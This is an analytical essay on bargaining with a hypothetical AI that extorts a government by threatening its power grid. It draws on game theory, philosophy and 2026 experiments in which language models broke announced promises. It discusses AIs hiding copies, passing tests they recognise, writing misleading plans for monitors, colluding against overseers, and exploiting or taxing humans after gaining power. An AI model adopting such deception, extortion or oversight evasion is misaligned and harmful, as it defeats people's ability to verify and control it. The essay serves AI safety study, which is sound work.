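*Negotiating Power* (Chadefaux, 2009) works through a two-period case that easily fits an AI and a government. The prize is worth 1 in each period, and the winner of a fight takes all of it from then on. The government loses 0.2 by fighting and weights the second period at 0.9. The AI's chance of winning rises from one third in the first period to three quarters in the second. If the government fights at once, it can expect two thirds of 1.9, less 0.2, or about 1.07. If it waits, the AI can hold it to 0.05 in the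 second period, which is what the government could then expect from fighting (0.25 − 0.2). Even if the AI let it have the whole prize in the first period, the government would get only 1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 1.045, so it fights at once.

Now suppose the AI gives up enough strength to keep its chance of winning at one third. People can then count on about 0.47 in the second period and will accept 0.65 in the first. The AI gets the rest in both periods. If it discounts as people do, that is worth 0.83 to it, compared with less than 0.63 from a fight, so weakening itself is in its own interest. It doesn't have to give up its whole gain in strength, since limiting its chance of winning to 72% instead of 75% would leave room for some deal.

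The chips that raise an AI's chance of winning from 30% to 70% would require a much larger reduction. The AI would have to give up something worth more than 30 percentage points to bring its chance back down to 37.5%.

Chadefaux accepts that a state can't hand over its knowledge, experience or morale, but argues that these are of little use without material resources, so the state can always compensate by giving up more of those. He illustrates this by writing power as M^α × I^(1−α), where M is material capabilities and I is immaterial ones. If the two matter equally and an AI's know-how quadruples, it can keep its power constant by giving up three quarters of its hardware. This argument works less well for an AI extortionist, because hardware is what it demanded, and if it wanted the chips in order to use them, it would gain nothing from a deal that took most of them away again.

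Chadefaux also shows that war can return when the prize is itself a source of power, as chips are, and the two sides differ in patience. Suppose an AI holds a quarter of the prize and its chance of winning a fight is the square root of its share. The AI cares only about the first of two periods, while people care equally about both. Each side loses 0.1 if they fight. The AI can expect 0.4 from fighting, so it won't settle for less than 0.4 now. People can expect 0.9 from fighting. If they agree to give the AI 0.4, they keep 0.6 now, but the AI's chance of winning rises to 63%, which leaves them only 0.27 later. Their total is 0.87, less than the 0.9 they expect from fighting, so they fight. Chadefaux finds that the problem goes away if the two sides can renegotiate often enough, which is another argument for short instalments.

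### What an AI could surrender

Access is the easiest thing for people to check. An AI could show engineers how it got into the grid and let them close the hole. The engineers could confirm that the hole was real and that they had closed it, but not that it was the only one.

Secrets are similar. An AI can't forget a security flaw on request, or at least can't prove that it has, but it can tell people about the flaw so that they can repair it. It could also reveal the signals its copies use to communicate, or let people read its logs. Disclosure avoids Chadefaux's difficulty about knowledge, because people can make the knowledge useless even though the AI keeps it.

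Another advantage for the AI of giving up access to one grid is that it loses strength only against the people who depend on that grid. Chadefaux notes that a state may refuse to disarm for one rival because it would become weaker against all the others. In his example, Iran could avoid this problem by limiting its long-range missiles, which would not weaken it against its neighbours. An AI might have the same worry about rival AIs if it were asked to delete half its copies, since that would weaken it against everyone.

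Copies are the hardest to deal with, because an AI can't prove that it hasn't kept one, and a single hidden copy on rented hardware could undo the whole reduction. Chadefaux's result doesn't cover hidden copies, because it assumes that both sides can see each other's capabilities.

A good search that finds nothing can make people much more confident that the AI has no hidden copy. Suppose they think there is an even chance that a copy exists, and that a search would find it 90% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance that one exists drops to 9%. If the search would find it only half the time, the chance drops to a third. Suppose also that an AI with a hidden copy would break its promise and have a 70% chance of winning, leaving people with 0.44, while an AI without one would keep its promise and leave them with 0.70. If a fight now is worth 0.56 to people, they should accept the deal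 unless the chance of a hidden copy is above about 54%. They should therefore accept even if only the weaker search has been done, provided it found nothing.

But the AI's agreement is itself evidence of a hidden copy. An AI with a hidden copy loses little by deleting the others, so it would readily agree. An AI without one would be putting itself under people's control. If the first kind always agreed and the second kind agreed only a quarter of the time, an agreement would raise the chance of a hidden copy from 50% to 80%. If the weaker search then found nothing, the chance would fall only to 67%, and people should refuse. If the better search found nothing, it would fall to 29%, and they could accept.

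An honest AI has good reason to hesitate before making such a concession. Chadefaux points out that a rising state that can't finely adjust its concession may give up too much and then have to rely on the other side's promise. An AI that deleted its last outside copy or accepted an off-switch would be in that position.

### Payment in things that add little power

Much of this trouble comes from paying an AI in chips. Schwarz and Sonin show that if payments don't affect the outcome of a war, a constant payment keeps the peace, even between sides with diminishing marginal utility. The aggressor whose payments rose to 1.62 would accept a steady 1 a year in a currency that was useless in war. Both series of payments would be worth the same to it at the start, but the steady one wouldn't leave the payer facing a stronger enemy.

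People could promise to keep the AI's weights in a secure archive after they retire it, instead of deleting them. Unlike giving the AI its weights, this leaves people holding the file, so they can delete it if the AI attacks. Storage is cheap, and some AIs might want it. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* notes that some existing models may prefer not to be retired, or to keep a voice through a blog. But storage is valuable only to an AI that cares about its own survival. It wouldn't help an AI that wants to prove theorems, because the AI can't work on them while it is archived. The archive also has to be secure, since a stored copy gives the AI one more thing to steal.

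People could also spend money on the AI's goals themselves. If it wants theorems proved, they could run the computations on their own machines and publish the results, and the AI would never control the chips. This works if the goal is harmless and the AI can confirm that people have done the work. It works less well if the AI already has chips of its own, because the concession can free those chips for use against people. An AI that was using half of its chips on theorems could leave the theorems to people and use that half to look for a way into the water system.

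### What a misaligned AI might accept

Since 2025, several AI safety researchers have proposed paying misaligned AIs to cooperate. Most have in mind an AI that could rebel rather than one that has already made a threat, but their work gives some idea of what an AI extortionist might settle for.

AIs that want something small are the easiest to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that developers should satisfy such wants, and stop if they notice the AI acting dangerously. For example, an AI that wanted developers to reinforce its behaviour might be content if they updated a copy of its weights that was not used for important work. The AI would then have less to gain by disempowering its developers and something to lose by trying. According to the essay, this stops being a solution once such AIs are vastly more powerful than humanity.

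Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to value resources in a way that makes it cheap to pay them to cooperate. In its main example, an AI with wealth w dollars has a utility of 1 − e^(−0.01w). Peace is possible here at a low price, even though the same type of curve ruled it out in Schwarz and Sonin's example. The AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe if it rebels and gets nothing if it fails. It believes there is a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise. Its utility cannot exceed 1 at any level of wealth, so rebelling has an expected utility of at most 0.5. A promise of about $394 is worth more to the AI than that, and is equivalent to roughly 10 cents a day at a discount rate of 10% a year.

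The curves lead to opposite results because Schwarz and Sonin's aggressor was certain of its gain from war, and risk aversion restrains an AI only if the AI might lose a war.

The AI's trust that it will be paid matters much more than the amount. If it thought it had a 60% chance of being paid and a 30% chance of winning a fight, about $69 would be enough. If its chance of winning were 50%, it would take $179. At 70%, no sum would be enough, because extra money is worth little to this AI once the payment is large, and it would be more likely to win a fight than to be paid. A concession that raised the AI's chance of winning could therefore make it impossible to buy off, even if a small payment would have been enough before.

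An AI that values each additional dollar as much as the last, and has an even chance of taking over, would want more than half of everything to forgo the attempt. Forethought points out that an AI with that much might soon be able to seize the rest, so the concession would itself shift the balance of power. A risk-averse AI's wages would buy it very little power by comparison. Paying a thousand copies 10 cents each per day would cost $100 a day, and developers could shut down any that spent their money suspiciously.

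An extortionist probably isn't this timid. An AI that risks destruction for a block of chips has shown that it will gamble to get more than a small payment, unless it thought it had nothing to lose because nobody had ever offered to pay it. The government could find out whether that was the reason by making an offer. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research explains in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that it doesn't matter for this purpose whether an AI has inner experiences, as long as it responds to incentives.

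The proposals also tend to assume a weaker AI. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* covers systems that have little chance of taking over or of creating a successor that could, so an AI with a 30% chance of beating a government is well outside its range. It also assumes that people can satisfy the AI's wants without giving up much, and that the AI has some basic trust in them. *Dealmaking AI* lists similar assumptions, including that the AI thinks people could detect a breach. An AI that has successfully hidden its copies may think it can cheat undetected.

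### Payment after the danger has passed

A government might offer to pay later, once it has secured the grid, so that the AI gets nothing it could use in a fight until people have little to fear from one. Forethought also suggests deferring payment, but because people may need years to judge whether an AI's safety research was honest. In its example, the $394 rises to about $633 if the AI has to wait five years.

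Deferring payment reverses the commitment problem, because the AI would have to give up its threat now and trust people to pay once they were the stronger side. Suppose the AI could expect 0.24 from fighting and would get nothing if people cheated it. It would accept an offer of 0.30 only if it thought people were at least 80% likely to pay, and an offer of 0.40 only if it thought they were at least 60% likely to. People can expect 0.56 from fighting, so they would never honestly offer more than 0.44, and the AI would reject even that if it thought they were less than about 55% likely to pay. A larger offer makes up for some distrust but also gives people more to gain by breaking their word.

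People can bind themselves to keep promises in ways that an AI can't. Forethought mentions company policies on honesty towards AIs, staff whose job is to pay them, a charitable trust with a legal duty to meet their reasonable requests, and rights for AIs to own property and make contracts. The government could pay money into a trust immediately, even if the AI would receive it only later. But courts generally refuse to enforce promises extracted by threats, so an extortionist would have weaker legal protection than an AI that had offered to cooperate.

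The AI would also have to believe that the trust existed. Developers control nearly everything an AI sees, and they routinely test models with invented situations. *Being honest with AIs* warns that an AI offered a large payment for evidence of its own misalignment might doubt that any part of the offer was real. Forethought expects genuine payments to help, because capable AIs will be good at working out the truth and because people can build a record of paying small sums. But a record of paying 10 cents a day is weak evidence that people would hand over two fifths of everything in dispute.

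### Paying for threats

A concession can leave the balance of power unchanged and still reward the AI for making a threat. Suppose an AI would gain 0.10 if its target conceded and lose 0.05 if the target refused, because the AI would have revealed its control of the grid for nothing. It should make the threat whenever it thinks the chance of a concession is above one in three. Giving it theorems instead of chips doesn't change that calculation if the AI values them equally. Offering theorems may even encourage threats, because a government is more likely to agree to a concession that seems safe.

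Most deals in the literature avoid this problem. The AI offers something people want, such as proof of its misalignment or work on making later systems safe, and people are better off for having received the offer. An extortionist offers only to refrain from a harm it has threatened. If other AIs learn that threats work, people may have to make repeated concessions to avoid the same harm.

The timing of the payments makes a large difference. If developers routinely store old models' weights and spend a little on those models' harmless goals, but stop when a model makes a threat, an AI that threatens them risks losing what it already receives. Starting the same payments only after a threat rewards the AI for making it. In the example, an AI that already received the 0.10 would have no reason to threaten anyone for it. It might still use a threat to get more, so standing payments protect people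 mainly against AIs that want little beyond what they already have.

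## Whether an AI could bind its stronger future self

The calculations so far assume that the AI will break its promise as soon as it gains from doing so. In the worst case considered earlier, where the chips would raise its chance of winning a fight from 30% to 70%, people therefore refuse and fight. Fighting is worth 0.24 of the stake to the AI and 0.56 to them. If the AI could bind itself to take no more than 0.30, people could meet its demand and keep 0.70, and both would be better off.

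The AI might bind itself by being the kind of agent that keeps any bargain it benefited from making. It might also change its goals so that it no longer wants to break the promise, or run a program that people can read and check.

### Keeping a bargain because it was worth making

An AI extortionist that wants chips now and can offer only later restraint in return is in the position of the traveller in Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem devised by the philosopher Derek Parfit. The traveller's car breaks down in the desert, and she has no money with her. The only other driver for miles will give her a lift if she pays him when they reach town, and he is an excellent judge of whether people mean what they say. Once they arrive, she will have nothing to gain by paying. If she always does whatever is best for her from that moment on, she won't pay, and he can tell, so he drives away. He would give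 a lift to a traveller who would pay.

The philosopher David Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, tells a similar story about two farmers. One needs help with his harvest next week, and the other needs help the week after. The first farmer is about to sell his farm and move to Florida, so his reputation no longer matters to him. If he wouldn't return the favour, his neighbour will realise this and refuse to help, and each will harvest alone.

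Gauthier concludes that the first farmer should judge whole courses of action rather than single acts. Promising sincerely and keeping his word is better for him than not promising. He would do better still by promising sincerely and then breaking his word, but he can't plan to do that, because nobody can sincerely promise to do what they already intend not to do. So it is rational to keep a promise if keeping it leaves you better off than if you had never made it. In earlier work, Gauthier called this constrained maximisation. The farmer still pursues his own interests, but he rules out acts that would have made his bargains impossible.

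An AI that reasoned like this would stop at 0.30 even in the worst case. Without the deal it would have had 0.24, so it has gained from its promise, and it would disregard the 0.56 it could now win by fighting.

The rule has a gap, because Gauthier lets the agent use what it has learned since making the promise. Suppose the AI discovers that its initial chance of winning was 40%, not 30%. A fight would then have been worth 0.32, more than the 0.30 it agreed to accept, and the rule would no longer require it to keep its promise. Gauthier's remedy is to let agents adopt general policies and ask whether the policy as a whole has left them better off. An AI with a policy of keeping its promises could then keep one that turned out worse for it than fighting would have been.

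But policies also make threats more dangerous. Gauthier argues that carrying out a single threat that has failed is normally irrational if doing so hurts the person who made it. An AI that followed his rule for single acts would keep its promise about the grid and would not cause a blackout that hurt it more than it helped. A policy of carrying out threats, however, can be rational even when some of the acts it requires are not. Gauthier's example is a firm that always retaliates when competitors cut their prices, even when it loses money by doing so, because the policy is profitable overall. An AI that expected many confrontations could reason the same way about blackouts.

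### Why keeping the promise still costs something

The standard reply is that a disposition can be worth having and still be irrational to act on. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, imagines two people on a desert island. One tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. The second protects himself by becoming someone who ignores all threats, which works because the first can see that he has changed. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The second did well to become someone who ignores threats, but Parfit thinks it would be absurd for him to ignore this one and die over a coconut.

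Parfit makes the same point about promises. Being trustworthy helps people while they negotiate, because others will then make deals with them. But when the time comes to keep the promise, trustworthiness may no longer benefit them, and they would then do better to lose it, if only for long enough to break their word.

A government needs to know whether the AI's disposition would last. If the AI has the disposition and keeps it, people get their 0.70 whichever philosopher is right about the word "rational". Parfit's reply is more worrying here for an AI than for a person. Most people can't switch off their honesty for an afternoon, but an AI with a block of chips might be able to retrain itself, or train a replacement that had never made the promise.

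### Rewriting the goals

Whether an AI would want to remove its disposition to keep promises depends on why it keeps them. If it does so only because this helps it prove more theorems, it has a reason to stop once promises get in the way of theorems. An AI that values keeping its word for its own sake has no such reason, because becoming a promise-breaker would make the future worse by its present standards.

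So an AI might try to give itself the second kind of goal before it asked for the chips. In the worst case, breaking the promise would gain it 0.56 − 0.30 = 0.26 of the stake, so it would have to value keeping its word at least that much. If the chips raised its chance of winning only to 50%, a value of 0.10 would be enough, and if they raised it to 90%, it would need 0.42. An AI unsure how strong it would become should therefore place a large value on keeping its word. It would lose nothing by doing so as long as it kept the promise, and it would get a deal worth more than a fight.

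It is hard for an AI to show people that it has changed its own goal. The goal is stored somewhere in billions of learned numbers, and an AI that had changed nothing could also claim that it had.

### Programs that read each other's code

Logicians have worked out what would happen if the two sides could read each other. They usually start from the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), both players get 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other loses 1. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so ordinary game theory predicts that both will defect and get 0.

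Now suppose each player submits a computer program to make the choice, and each program can read the other's code before it moves. Two programs are in "program equilibrium" if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Programs that cooperate can be in such an equilibrium. For example, a program called CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so two CliqueBots get 2 each, and a player who swaps in a program that defects gets 0 instead. But CliqueBot is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that, for a program of this type, adding even a comment to one copy would make the other defect.

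Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a more flexible program, FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

When FairBot meets another FairBot, each seems to be waiting for the other, but they cooperate because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. The theorem guarantees that if a proof system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S itself.

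1. From the code, anyone can prove that if there is a proof that the first FairBot cooperates, the second will cooperate, and the other way round.
2. So if there is a proof that both cooperate, each will find the part it needs, and both will cooperate.
3. The statement "both cooperate" is therefore true if it has a proof, and the system can show this.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove "both cooperate".
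5. Each FairBot finds that proof and cooperates.

The two programs can be in different programming languages. The result also holds for programs that search only for proofs up to some length, if the limit is high enough, and Duclaux and colleagues have checked this version by computer. FairBot's main weakness is that it cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, though it could safely exploit that program. Barasz and colleagues fix this with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

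### What people would have to verify

In the prisoner's dilemma both players choose at once, so each has to work out what the other will do. In the grid deal people hand over the chips first and the AI can see whether the chips have arrived, so only people need a proof about what the other side will do.

A proof that the AI will keep its promise would have to cover the program that will control the chips next year, including anything the AI might replace itself with. A proof about a copy the AI displayed for inspection would be worthless if the AI ran a different program. The proof would also have to hold after the AI had become stronger and learned things that nobody could foresee.

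Nobody can prove anything like this about a large neural network, because its behaviour depends on learned numbers rather than readable instructions. Some researchers have looked for looser substitutes for formal proof. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models to interpret the other side's code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models write programs that read each other's code, and the models learn to adapt to what they find. In both cases, the code being read is a short program. An extortionist could hand its chips to such a program, but people would still have to make sure that the extortionist couldn't take them back.

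### How an AI might make a commitment and communicate it

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (Center on Long-Term Risk, June 2026) describes how advanced AIs might use such commitments with each other. It divides a negotiation into two phases. In the first, each AI commits to a bargaining procedure. In the second, once each knows the other's procedure, they state their demands and what they will do if those demands conflict.

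During the first phase, an AI can commit to a limit on its procedure, such as never accepting less than half, and try to make this verifiable. It can also open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking longer or developing better ways to commit. Commitments need not be complete. An AI might first hand its remaining decisions to a successor it has trained to reason in a particular way, and settle the details later. DiGiovanni's suggestions for making commitments include further training to change an AI's goals, tools for reading its internal workings, and bargaining rules in a public document that outsiders can audit.

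DiGiovanni assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side hides anything, which removes most of the difficulty people face with an extortionist. But the model is useful for seeing what would follow if an AI learned to bind itself, and not all of it would be good for people.

In the grid example, an AI that could commit to stopping at 0.30 could also commit to fighting unless it got 0.44. Conceding would leave people with 0.56, the same as they could expect from a fight, so they would have no reason to refuse but would gain nothing from the AI's ability to commit. If the AI could also commit to a fight that would destroy half the stake, people could expect only 0.35 from fighting, and the AI could demand up to 0.65.

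People could respond with commitments of their own, but if the AI had bound itself to take 0.44 and the government had bound itself to keep 0.70, they would fight. DiGiovanni notes that one side might close its communication channels so that the other gains less by committing first, but this is risky because the other may do the same. A government might therefore want AIs to be able to bind themselves to restraint but not to threats, but it is hard to see how they could develop one ability without the other.

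### The objection that people can't tell a real promise from a false one

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that people should not make such deals at all. In their example, an AI that people can still shut down asks them to let it grow into a superintelligence. In return, it promises to spend a good part of the universe's resources on a future they would like.

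They first argue that the AI won't keep its word out of honour. Humans often keep promises even when it doesn't pay, probably because a general dislike of cheating evolved more easily than an instinct for when cheating is safe. Training an AI is a different process and is unlikely to produce the same shortcut. Even if it produced some preference for keeping promises, that preference would probably take a strange form as the AI matured. Human honour also tends to fail when one side becomes much stronger, as when European colonists broke treaties with Native Americans. They add that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep its word, because nobody could punish it.

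In their main argument, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that the AI could bind itself. Suppose a developer and its AI both know that a reckless rival is two months from building a superintelligence that would destroy them both. The AI has every reason to offer an honest deal. But an AI that had committed itself would say the same thing as one that was lying or one that was mistaken about what it would later want. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart should pay only if at least 80% of the cars on offer work.

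Worse, an AI might keep its promises only to those able to check them, just as a clever salesman can sell working cars to customers who know about engines and broken ones to everybody else. The AI's past honesty towards experts would then give a government that couldn't check no reason to trust it.

The AI might offer people tools for reading its mind. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people couldn't tell whether the tools worked. A less capable AI might be wrong about its future self, and a very capable one could build tools that fooled people, or safeguards it knew how to get around.

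Finally, they say that the later system should count as a different person. A weaker AI might sincerely promise restraint, because its developers had trained it to talk like an honourable human and that training still controlled much of what it did. They don't expect this to survive the change to superintelligence, just as most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that FairBot shows how promises could work between minds that can read each other. Two superintelligences might be able to make such promises, but humans can't. People would need to see how the mature AI would decide, and the AI would need to know that people would never have released an AI that would cheat. The AI would gain from being honest only if both conditions were met.

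### Smaller gains in power

The argument is about superintelligence, and it is much weaker when the concession adds less power. An AI that still risks losing a fight may keep its promise even if it has no honour. In the earlier example, the AI kept its promise when the chips raised its chance of winning to only 35%, so people didn't need to know its character.

At 50%, the AI would break a non-binding promise, but people would still do better to concede than to refuse, so they don't need to trust it. At 70%, they should concede only if they think the chance that the AI has truly bound itself is above about 46%, by the same arithmetic as for an AI that may have a hidden copy. If the concession would let the AI take everything, the threshold rises to 80%, the same as for the used car.

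So for moderate shifts in power, people don't need to be nearly certain. But the objection that they can't tell honest AIs from dishonest ones applies equally to an AI that is no cleverer than they are. If a dishonest AI would give the same assurances as an honest one, those assurances add nothing to people's confidence, and they would need some other basis for their 46%.

Whether the stronger AI is like a different person depends on what the AI does with the chips. If it only runs more copies of itself, the copies have the same weights as the AI that made the promise. They may act differently in new circumstances, but they keep whatever disposition its training produced. If it trains a successor, people face a system that never made the promise. They could reduce this risk by allowing the AI only to run copies, which is possible on machines they monitor.

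An AI that builds a successor will want to make sure the successor shares its goals. If it can do that, it can probably also get the successor to keep its promises. If it can't, the successor threatens the AI's own plans as well as people's, so the AI has a reason not to build one.

### Whether partial verification would help

Others may be able to see some of an AI's reasoning, rather than all or none of it. Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that get only partial information about each other. They proved that if each player could change what its program does without changing what the other sees, the possible outcomes are the same as if neither could see anything. In the prisoner's dilemma, both then defect.

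Testing is one example. If people see only how an AI behaves in tests, it can behave well in those and differently everywhere else. Tests then restrain it only if it can't tell them from real use.

They also simulated populations of eight simple programs, in which the more successful ones spread. They measured transparency, from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the other program that the information removed, and varied how sure the programs had to be before cooperating. When programs had to be 80% sure, every population ended in mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47 and in full cooperation at 0.48. Programs that had to be only 50% sure reached full cooperation at 0.14 or less, depending on the type of information, and those that had to be certain did so only at full transparency. These exact thresholds depend on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite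 assumption, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but without a single cut-off.

The figures aren't evidence about real AIs, but the pattern fits the grid example. Suppose people think there is a 40% chance that the AI has really bound itself, which is too low to justify conceding in the worst case. Suppose they also have a test that a committed AI always passes and an uncommitted one passes half the time. If the AI passes, the chance rises to 57%, and they should concede. If the concession would let the AI take everything, they would need a test that an uncommitted AI passes at most about 17% of the time. If an uncommitted AI can recognise the test, it will always pass, and the chance stays at 40%.

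Duclaux and colleagues treat cooperation as a danger because they worry about AIs colluding against the people who oversee them. AIs that could read one another much better than people can might make binding deals among themselves and leave people out.

### Whether language models keep their promises

Two experiments from 2026 measured how often language models do what they have announced when another choice may benefit them more. The first, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested nine models in six one-shot games. One was the diner's dilemma, in which a group splits a restaurant bill equally. With five diners, anyone who switches from the cheap dish to the expensive one gains $3.80, but all five are worse off if everyone does it. The researchers told each model what it and the others had publicly announced, then asked for its actual choice.

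On average, the models broke their promises in 56.6% of cases. They did so 72.9% of the time when they could gain without harming the group, but 38.4% of the time when their gain would come at the group's expense. In most cases, their written reasoning showed little or no recognition that they were breaking a promise.

This is weak evidence about sincere promises, because the researchers assigned the announcements that the models then abandoned. They also instructed the models to maximise their payoff, with no mention of keeping their word.

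The second experiment dealt with the first of these problems. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five models play similar games for ten rounds. In each round, every model wrote a private plan, made its own public announcement, and then acted. The models were GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6, all of which now have successors.

In groups of identical models, the share of broken promises ranged from 0% to 98.6% and depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its promises in a game where the group's reward depended on the member who worked least, but it broke 61.9% of them in a game where one player had to volunteer to make a sacrifice for everyone. GPT-5.2's rate ranged from 15.3% to 96.7%. Where models broke promises most often, in more than 90% of cases they had already stated the deception in their private plans.

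Some of these lies did no harm. Llama 4 Maverick broke 98.4% of its promises in the diner's dilemma, mostly by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, which left the whole group better off. Reliability also changed with experience. Claude Opus 4.6 broke every promise in its first round of the diner's dilemma and only 6% in the second, while GPT-5.2 became less reliable over time in the volunteering game.

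No model in either experiment became stronger because somebody had trusted it. But the results bear on what a government could infer from an AI's record. The same model was perfectly honest in one game and mostly dishonest in another, and conceding chips to an AI changes the situation it faces. An AI that had kept a hundred small promises while weak would have shown how it behaves when people can easily punish it. It might behave the same way after gaining the chips, but the record wouldn't establish that.

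### Checking what an AI intends

Reading a model's plans would have exposed many of the lies in the second experiment. It would have helped much less in the first, where models broke promises without mentioning them. Shi and colleagues warn that a written plan is just more text from the model, and may not reflect the computation that produces its choice. An extortionist that knew people were reading its plans could write harmless-looking ones.

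Interpretability researchers try to get around this by studying a network's internal workings directly. Duclaux and colleagues expect this work to help identify the features of a model that let others predict its behaviour, but say much work remains before their theory applies to large networks. People also need to know what the AI will do once it has the chips, which Yudkowsky and Soares think is far harder to find out than whether it believes its own promise now.

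An AI's promise may be easier to check if the AI will only run more copies of itself, because engineers can test a copy now but can't test a successor that doesn't exist yet. They could place the copy in a simulation where the chips have already arrived, the hole in the grid is open again and nobody seems to be watching, and see whether it keeps the promise. The result would mean little if the copy realised it was being tested, and recent models often suspect this. Interpretability might be more useful for detecting that suspicion than for certifying a promise. Engineers could then discard the results it affected.

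## Whether a stronger AI would gain from restraint anyway

An AI extortionist that hasn't bound itself, and whose intentions nobody can check, might still hold back if it would lose more than it gained by attacking people. The economist Thompson (2026) argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that this could be true even of an AI far stronger than any government. People make things the AI wants, and if it ruins those people, it loses whatever they would have made later.

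But an AI can have a reason to spare people without having a reason to keep its promise. In the grid example, the AI promised to leave the grid alone and take no more than 0.30 of the stake. If it later took 0.80 and let people live on the rest, it would break that promise but still behave much as Thompson predicts.

### An AI that profits from human output

Thompson's AI wants to make paperclips and gives no weight to human welfare. It needs zinc, which people own. It can buy the zinc or steal it, and stealing is cheaper.

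Thompson begins with people who are still strong enough to punish theft, for example by fining the AI, capping its electricity or cutting off its internet access. The AI gets S if it steals unpunished, E if it trades, and −P if it steals and is punished, where S > E > −P. It therefore trades if it expects punishment. People will punish it only if they would lose less by doing so (C) than they lose from the theft (H), or C < H. If they would lose 5 by punishing the AI and the stolen zinc was worth only 3, they would leave the theft unpunished. Thompson applies the same logic to an AI that gets what it wants by blackmail. Conceding chips to the AI could remove this protection just by raising C.

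He then supposes that people can no longer punish the AI, but can move some of their production to the territory of an equally strong rival that takes less. The game now repeats. An AI that steals everything gets S once and a smaller amount, s, in every later period, because people have left. It could instead skim a moderate amount, T, which gives them no reason to leave. Skimming is better for the AI if

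T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ),

which rearranges to

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

Suppose the AI could take either 10 immediately and 2 in each later period, or 4 every period. It would take 4 every period if its discount factor, δ, was at least 0.75.

People may have nowhere else to go, because the AIs collude or one is much stronger than the rest. Drawing on the economist Mancur Olson, Thompson argues that a patient AI would still limit what it took, since it would have an "encompassing interest" in its victims. A ruler who can tax everything people will ever make loses by ruining them. The condition is the same as before, except that s is now low because people who have lost everything have little reason to make more. Thompson expects an AI to be patient enough, because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan.

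Thompson's last case is an AI with only one chance to take from people, so it has no stake in their future. If they have a stock of zinc, it will steal all of it. They can defend themselves by keeping no stock and making only what they need to live on. The AI can then get more only by paying in advance for zinc they haven't made yet. Thompson bases this on Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa. The AI pays if β ≥ I/E, where β is the weight it gives to the later delivery, I is what it would get by ignoring people and doing something else, and E is what it would get from trade. If trade was worth 5 to it and ignoring people was worth 4, β would have to be at least 0.8.

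| People's position | The AI holds back if | What the AI does then | Would it keep a promise to stop at 0.30? |
|---|---|---|---|
| They can punish theft | C < H | Trades | Yes, while punishing it is worthwhile |
| They can move to a rival AI | δ(S − s) ≥ S − T | Skims | Only if taking more would drive people away |
| They are trapped | δ(S − s) ≥ S − T | Taxes | Only if a higher tax would bring in less |
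| The AI has one chance to take | β ≥ I/E | Pays in advance for new goods | No, it would take anything that already existed |

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only when people can't credibly punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted.

### Spared but not paid

In the two middle cases, the AI never trades, because Thompson assumes that it gains more by taking from people than by buying from them, even after it has already robbed them. An AI that has become too strong to punish would therefore break a promise to take nothing more, and its patience would affect only how much it took.

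That could still be a lot. Suppose the stake is everything people could produce if nobody taxed them, and each percentage point of tax reduces output by 1% of that amount. The AI would collect the most at a tax of 50%, which would halve output and leave 0.25 each for the AI and for people. In the running example, people could expect 0.56 by fighting before they handed over the chips. They should therefore refuse a concession that led to such a tax, even if they were sure the AI would never destroy them.

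If output fell only half as fast, the AI would gain most from a tax of 100%. Thompson considers this possibility, which he calls enslavement, and argues that a patient owner would still provide food, healthcare and education if these raised output. That would protect people against extinction, if that is their main fear, though few would call it restraint.

Thompson also suggests that an AI might accept a fixed tax schedule or a hard cap on its share, so that people would invest more and the AI would have more to tax. That would come close to the original promise, but it depends on whether the AI can bind itself.

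He describes payment in advance as the bleakest of the four cases, yet when the AI is patient enough, people in his model get the full gains from trade, which is more than they keep under a tax. But the game ends before the AI could take its payment back, so people would be safer asking for things they use up, such as medicine, than for things the AI could seize later. They also can't withhold work from an AI that can force them to do it.

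### Ordinary trade instead of a peace treaty

Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib seek better terms than these. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies already can. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib explains the intuition that how advanced AIs treat people will depend partly on how people treat them.

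Their argument starts from a game in which people and an AI of roughly human-level power can each attack or ignore the other. If both hold back, each gets 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack.

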